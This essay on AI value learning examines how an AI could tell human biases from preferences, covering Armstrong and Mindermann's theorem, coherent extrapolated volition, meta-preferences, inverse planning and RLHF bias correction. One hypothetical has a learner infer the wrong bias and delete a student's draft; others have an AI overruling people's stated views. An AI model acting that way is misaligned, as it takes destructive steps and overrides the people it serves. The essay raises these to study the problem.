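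In the discussion under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a commenter called Veedrac rejects the whole approach, arguing that preferring a happy life to one of pure agony is a fact about a physical person and that anyone who denies it is mistaken. Veedrac adds that we could build a thermometer that gives hotter things lower numbers, but that would not make temperature subjective. Armstrong thinks that having preferences is an interpretation we place on people, and that it feels like a fact because evolution gave us all similar machinery for empathy. An AI without this machinery could predict everything we do and still conclude that we are fully rational, and Armstrong says it "would not be wrong."

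I think Veedrac is right that agony is bad for the person who feels it, and an observer who understood agony could probably rule out the reversed pair. But that observer would be relying on more than behavior, so this doesn't refute the theorem. Knowing that people dislike agony also doesn't help us decide whether a woman's reluctance to vaccinate her child is a mistake.

### Looking inside the brain

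The policy covers only what a person does, so a natural proposal is to look also at how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this in an appendix, using a poker example. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he has it. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

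If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was *below* half. So internal structure can distinguish between explanations that both fit this behavior. But we can read the code this way only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and brains don't have named variables.

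Armstrong (2020) says in *Learning human preferences* that the theorem matters in practice and is not a form of radical skepticism. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Armstrong answered in a later post that a complete wiring diagram still leaves open which parts to call "preferences". One could give that label to a part that merely passes signals along, and count the rest of the brain as the planner.

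The same problem affects what people say about themselves, because speech is also behavior. When a woman says that the random number should not have influenced her bid, we naturally take this as evidence that anchoring is a bias, but an observer has to decide whether to treat her statement as a sincere report or as something like a politician's speech.

With the right assumption, brain structure could help a lot in telling biases from preferences. In the model in *Anchoring vs Taste*, the taste of a chocolate affects a person's valuation through a particular internal component, while an anchor affects it without passing through that component. If we count only what passes through the component as a preference, then taste is a preference and anchoring is a bias, as we would expect. An agent that behaves the same way but has the two routes swapped gets the opposite labels.

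Not every bias would show up in this way, though. *What are biases anyway multiple type signatures* compares the formal shapes biases can take. Limited reasoning ability changes how an agent predicts consequences, and weakness of will changes how much weight it gives to short-term preferences. But prejudice has the same shape as a preference. We call it a bias because many people who have it don't endorse it and would rather not have it.

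### Recent results

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who learn from the results as they repeatedly choose among options that can succeed or fail. Some users misperceive a fixed share of outcomes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a user recognizes 90% of successes but mistakes 30% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will then seem to her to succeed 60% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). She will choose exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time, so someone who sees only her choices can only guess which of the two users she is.

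Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect it by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, but a user who is already confident in it and discounts bad news keeps choosing it. It is an open question whether anyone could detect this bias without intervening.

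This is real progress, but the proof assumes the user wants successes and is either unbiased or biased in one specified way. A user who valued loyalty to her first choice might also stick with it through a run of failures, and the test would classify her loyalty as confirmation bias.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention whose behavior IRL could not reproduce, even after the researchers added extra rewards and allowed for random errors and impatience. This does not contradict the theorem, because the researchers considered only certain kinds of extra reward. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any reward function, including one that rewards the driver for each thing he happens to do. Restricting the possible rewards can therefore expose a bias, but the restriction needs justification.

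*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that if two possible worlds would produce the same records of a person but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only those records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the records are. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can each resolve the ambiguity. Beliefs are similarly hard to infer, since *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly recoverable from its behavior.

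### Comparison with Oesterheld's problem

Oesterheld's post came out several months before Armstrong and Mindermann's December 2017 preprint, which does not cite him. Both concern behavior that one can interpret either as an error or as something the person values. The bird survey in the previous section fits either interpretation.

But the theorem gets its generality from alternatives that nobody believes, such as that people are indifferent to everything or hate everything they do. Armstrong says that two bits of information would be enough to exclude these degenerate pairs. He adds that others almost as strange would take their place, so an AI would need more assumptions, though many of these would be uncontroversial. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two less outlandish examples. An AI might conclude that people do not really want the coffee they drink,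 or that they really want heroin and avoid it by mistake. Most of us would immediately reject the heroin theory, but the coffee theory is true of some people.

Oesterheld's alternatives are both sensible. We can assume that the woman who thinks a second trillion happy people would add less value than the first is fairly rational, means what she says and wants good things for people. Those assumptions would let an AI rule out the theorem's absurd alternatives, but they are compatible with her view being either a bias or a preference.

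More information about her mind might not settle it either. In *Implicit Preferences*, Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) show that, under certain assumptions, choices can reveal two layers of preference. They describe a hiring manager who always chooses a woman over an equally qualified man, but always chooses the man when their qualifications differ. His choices are good evidence that he has two conflicting tendencies. If he disowns one, we have a reason to call it a bias, but he might endorse both or never have thought about them.

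Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair "reasonable" if it fits human judgments about rationality. That works for anchoring, because almost everyone agrees that it is a bias. The difficulty there is getting the shared judgment into a machine. In Oesterheld's cases, people disagree about the judgment. A perfect brain scan might show that the woman's view began as a failure to imagine large numbers, and that she has since thought about it carefully and endorsed it. Two people could accept every detail of the scan and still disagree about whether to correct her.

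## Deciding what to correct in extrapolated volition and value learning

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky described the steps in a comment on a LessWrong post that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote. Suppose a man is about to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. The AI first builds a model that accurately predicts what he will do, including that he will drink the bleach. It then separates what he values from what he believes, and this is where it must tell value from error. Finally, it replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. In the corrected model, he chooses water.

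Correcting a person's beliefs while keeping their values works if every part of their thinking is one or the other, but biases often fit neither category. A parent might refuse a vaccine that is safer than the flu. The AI should correct her belief if she refuses because she has the risks wrong, but leave her wish alone if she refuses because she can't bear to cause her child's death herself. She may instead be giving losses more weight than gains, which is not a belief about the vaccine and not clearly something she wants. The AI has to classify this habit as a belief or a value before it can run its model of her. Simulating longer reflection doesn't help, because the habit will influence the conclusions unless someone has already removed it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an accurate model of a person would be very messy and that getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

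### Letting the person decide

The natural answer is to let the person whose values are being idealized decide, through her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, including how they should be corrected. One respondent to the bird survey might be embarrassed to learn that she would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000, and want an AI to count every bird equally. Another might stand by her answer. The AI could then correct the first respondent's values and leave the second's alone, without imposing a standard on either.

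Yudkowsky's definition of CEV includes our preferences about how our values are idealized, since it refers to our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Oesterheld also accepts this idea. He argues that we should follow other agents' meta-preferences about idealization because we can then expect them to idealize our values the way we want. But he thinks this solves the problem "only theoretically", since it seems very difficult to find out which procedures the others would approve. He was writing about agents in distant parts of the multiverse, whom nobody can ask. We can ask humans, but most have probably never considered whether they want their omission bias removed.

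Meta-preferences can also be biased. Suppose the second woman defends her answers only because she hates admitting mistakes. We might want to correct that tendency before relying on her defense, but then we need to know whether she wants it corrected, and her answer may be biased in the same way.

We could stop this regress by treating her present meta-preferences as final. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that she could then never be wrong about how to correct herself. If she approved a procedure and later learned that it would erase something she cherished, she might reasonably conclude that the procedure was wrong. He also questions whether a desire about desires should always take priority. When a man feels malice toward a colleague and wishes he didn't, most of us side with the wish, but that may be because malice is bad. If a man is instinctively kind to strangers and wishes, for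 ideological reasons, that he were harsher, most of us would side with the instinct.

We could instead rely on the meta-preferences she would have after the correction, but almost any procedure can pass this test. As Carlsmith points out, someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, because they would think it had shown them how important paperclips are.

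Armstrong raises a further problem in *What are biases anyway?* People endorse preferences that conflict, so combining a person's preferences into a single reward function means sacrificing some that the person endorses. Relative to the final reward function, the sacrificed preferences are biases. For example, the parent might endorse both protecting her child and never causing the child's death, but an AI deciding about the vaccine cannot fully respect both.

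Meta-preferences are still good evidence when people give the same answer however we phrase the question. Almost everyone rejects the influence of a random number on how much they would pay for something, and Armstrong suggests in *Three anchorings* that people agree so widely because they have similar internal models. Meta-preferences are weakest as evidence when people disagree or have no settled view, which is also when we most need them.

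### Order effects and motivated idealization

A person's view of her own biases may depend on what she hears first. Oesterheld cites a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that even philosophers judge thought experiments differently depending on the order in which they consider them. He worries that someone who could settle permanently into more than one position may have no unique set of idealized preferences.

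Suppose a woman has no firm view about whether a second trillion happy people would add as much value as the first. If she reads about the bird survey first, she may decide not to trust her feelings about large numbers, and dismiss any later doubts about the second trillion as scope neglect. If she starts with a good argument against creating ever more people, she may conclude that additional lives matter less, and find the survey answers sensible. She ends up with the same information either way, but the order in which she learns it can affect whether she wants to correct or keep her tendency to give less weight to additional lives when the numbers are large.

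Whoever chooses the order can also push the result toward their own views without meaning to. Oesterheld, who is concerned about wild animal suffering, uses himself as an example. He might assume that deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, would change their minds if they learned about evolution and wild animal suffering, and perhaps even support destroying habitats. But environmentalists could equally decide that he has never properly contemplated the beauty of nature, and that his idealized self would want them to spread it to other planets. Oesterheld would not accept this as a legitimate idealization, because it would reinforce the case for conservation without giving him new arguments or a balanced view. He compares it to a mother who reasons that everyone would put her son ahead of other children if they had spent as much time with him as she has.

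Oesterheld notes some evidence against his prediction about the deep ecologists, which is that many biologists seem to care about conservation even though they presumably understand evolution. One of his replies is that people who already care about the environment are more likely to study biology. Appealing to biases makes this kind of reasoning even easier. He could attribute the environmentalists' view to status quo bias, and they could say that a few vivid scenes of predation have distorted his view.

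One safeguard is to ask whether we would accept the same procedure from people who disagree with us. This test rules out the mother's procedure. But Oesterheld and the environmentalists might both accept "learn the facts and remove your biases" and still disagree about which biases to remove.

### Whether reflection leaves a choice

Carlsmith draws a more radical conclusion. On the view he is examining, a person's values are whatever the right idealization produces, so we cannot find the right idealization by checking whether it preserves her values. He contrasts humans with an imagined robot that has the goal "maximize paperclips" written in a particular place in its code. Its programmers could make it smarter and better informed, then check that the goal was still there, so they could easily distinguish correcting its errors from changing its values. We cannot do the same for humans, because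 their values are not written in any such place.

More facts don't settle whether a response is a bias or a preference. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist could predict perfectly how the novel would change her and still not know whether the change would be insight or a kind of brainwashing. Similarly, a woman with a perfect scan of her brain would still have to decide how much each additional bird matters to her.

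He therefore suggests treating our idealized selves as advisers. Their advice may be excellent, but we have to choose whether to take it, and our choice partly creates our values. He admits that he has not worked out how such a choice can avoid being arbitrary. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether a woman's tendency is a bias until she decides, so an AI that decides for her has not discovered what she wants.

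The best reply for CEV is that it does not need a complete answer. crazy88 and a co-author distinguish it from theories that *define* a person's good as what an ideal adviser would recommend, which have to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is only a way for an AI to estimate what people value, and it succeeds if the estimate is accurate enough to produce a good outcome. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and letting these versions vote and trade in a kind of parliament. The parliament could include both the woman who read the bird survey first and the one who read it last. Carlsmith grants part of this. He doubts that many of his idealized selves would want to spend their time eating bricks, so the versions could agree about a lot even if they disagree about some things.

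This is a good reply where the versions mostly agree, but in contested cases the result can depend on which versions are in the parliament. The earlier gamble, which risks extinction for a chance of two trillion people instead of a certain one trillion, is worth 1.2 times the certain future to members who value every life equally, but only about 0.85 times to those who use the square-root formula. If the AI averages these figures, it will gamble whenever more than 43% of the members value every life equally. If the members take a majority vote, the threshold is 50%. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back where people's wishes conflict, but if holding back means keeping the certain future, it produces the outcome that the members who use the square-root formula prefer.

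### Error models in value learning

Value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, also requires telling biases from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the learner needs some assumption about how people make mistakes. When designers choose that assumption, they answer Oesterheld's question, whether or not they realize it.

The most common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*. If options A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person chooses A is

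1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If A is better by one unit, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% of the time when β is 3, and half the time when β is 0. Mistakes in this model are random slips, which are more common when the options are close in value. A tendency that always pushes choices in the same direction doesn't look like a slip, so the learner counts it as a preference. If people kept refusing to pay more for nets that save more birds, the learner would conclude that they care little about the additional birds.

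A learner can mistake biases for preferences in ordinary cases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A learner that allows only for random errors cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to miss the deadline. Assuming the wrong bias may be even worse. If the learner assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

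The biases on Armstrong's list are hard to capture in one model because they affect decisions at different points. Availability bias affects how much weight people give to information they already have. Priming affects which features of a choice stand out. A recommender system that shows someone increasingly extreme videos can change the preferences themselves. A learner that corrects only for weakness of will would misclassify these other effects as preferences or noise.

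One early approach was to specify the possible errors in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. These people could have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop was open, and could discount the future hyperbolically. In a simple version of hyperbolic discounting, a person divides a reward by one plus the delay in days. She values $110 in 31 days at $3.44 and $100 in 30 days at $3.23, so she plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, she values the $100 at $100 and the $110 at only $55, so she takes the $100.

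A simulated person who discounts like this may set out for a vegetarian cafe, pass a donut store on the way and give in. If she foresees the temptation, she may take a longer route to avoid it. The researchers gave their learner three trips by the same person, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe. It assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe, while a learner that did not account for inconsistency over time inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 human participants shown the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe.

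With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the participants may have been evenly split. Their answers also show only how people interpret such behavior, not whether the interpretation is correct. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to this standard. The learner infers what the person would prefer without discounting, so its designers had already decided that impatience is an error. That seems right for one of their examples, a person who smokes every day and wants to quit. It is less clear for someone who plans to have a salad, eats a donut instead and is perfectly happy about it.

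Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data. They simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence and short-sighted planning, trained a neural network to imitate how an agent turns rewards into actions, and used it to infer rewards from actions. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that the learner already knew its rewards in some tasks. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the harm from using a neural network that only approximated planning far outweighed this benefit.

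Better networks might solve that problem, but the assumptions would still cause trouble in Oesterheld's cases. To tell the learner people's true rewards in a task about saving birds, someone would first have to decide whether people value every bird equally. Assuming instead that people are close to optimal makes the learner more likely to treat a disputed tendency as a preference.

### Two layers of preference

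Cunningham and de Quidt describe a hiring manager who favors women when the candidates are equally qualified and men when their qualifications differ. He picks a woman with an MBA over a man with an MBA, the man with the MBA over a woman with a PhD, the woman with the PhD over a man with a PhD, and the man with the PhD over the woman with the MBA. No fixed ranking of the candidates fits this cycle of choices, which makes it a puzzle for these learners. Cunningham and de Quidt infer that he has an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men, and that the implicit preference has more influence when the candidates differ in more than gender.

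They describe three possible explanations for this pattern. He may prefer men but follow a rule against choosing a man over an equally qualified woman. He may prefer men but want to appear unprejudiced, and worry less about appearances when a difference in qualifications gives him an excuse. Or he may believe that gender is irrelevant but have an unconscious good feeling about male candidates, which he can set aside only when nothing else distinguishes the two.

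If he is protecting his reputation, his true preference is for men. If he has an unconscious association, the tendency to favor men is the bias. If he is following a rule, the answer depends on whether his employer imposed it or he accepts it as a moral principle. In all three cases, most people would want to stop him from favoring men because it is unfair to women. That is a good reason to overrule him, but it doesn't show that he is mistaken about what he wants.

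Cunningham and de Quidt also found evidence of implicit selfishness in data from an earlier experiment, which raises the same difficulty. People with this pattern may be selfish and want to look generous, or they may want to be generous and sometimes lapse. An AI trying to help them would need to know which is true, and might not be able to tell from their choices alone.

### Correcting human ratings

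Chatbot developers face a version of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If a bias affects the ratings, training can pass it on to the chatbot.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's state while labeling could plausibly distort preference data, and that researchers can test for this. But finding that ratings change with a rater's state would not show which ratings to keep. Few people would object to discounting an exhausted rater's ratings. It is harder to choose between the ratings someone gives when she is calm and those she gives when a story has moved her.

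Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, correct for biases automatically. Most RLHF uses the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, which treats every rating as equally reliable. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate the probability that a bias influenced each rating, and lower β when that probability is high. With one illustrative choice of settings, β would be 0.98 for a rating with a 10% chance of bias and 0.02 for a rating with a 90% chance, so the second rating would have almost no effect on training.

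The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had one answer they treated as correct and another that reflected a bias. They used no human raters and instead simulated biased ones by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A small language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, less than 2% of the time after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% of the time after training with the adjustable β.

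This large effect depends on knowing which answers are biased. For the 21 biases that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The method also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to get the answer backward.

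Horter and colleagues assume that raters have true preferences that biases can hide, which Sugden would dispute. They acknowledge that letting a language model override what people say risks being paternalistic. They defend their method by saying that they reinterpret ratings only in situations where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defense is convincing for one of their examples, in which people judge a woman named Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That judgment must be wrong, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But psychologists have also studied omission bias for decades, and their experiments have not settled whether it is always a mistake. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they class as a social bias rather than a cognitive one, so their results don't show how the method would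 handle someone like the hiring manager.

Suppose a rater gives less weight to a second trillion people than to the first, and prefers a response because it does the same. A language model trained on the psychological literature might well flag her rating as scope neglect, and the rating would then have little effect on training. Nobody could check whether the flag was correct without first deciding whether she had made a mistake. Developers could instead explain scope neglect to her, ask whether she stands by her rating, and give it full weight if she does. She could then overrule the language model, although her answer might depend on how they worded the explanation.
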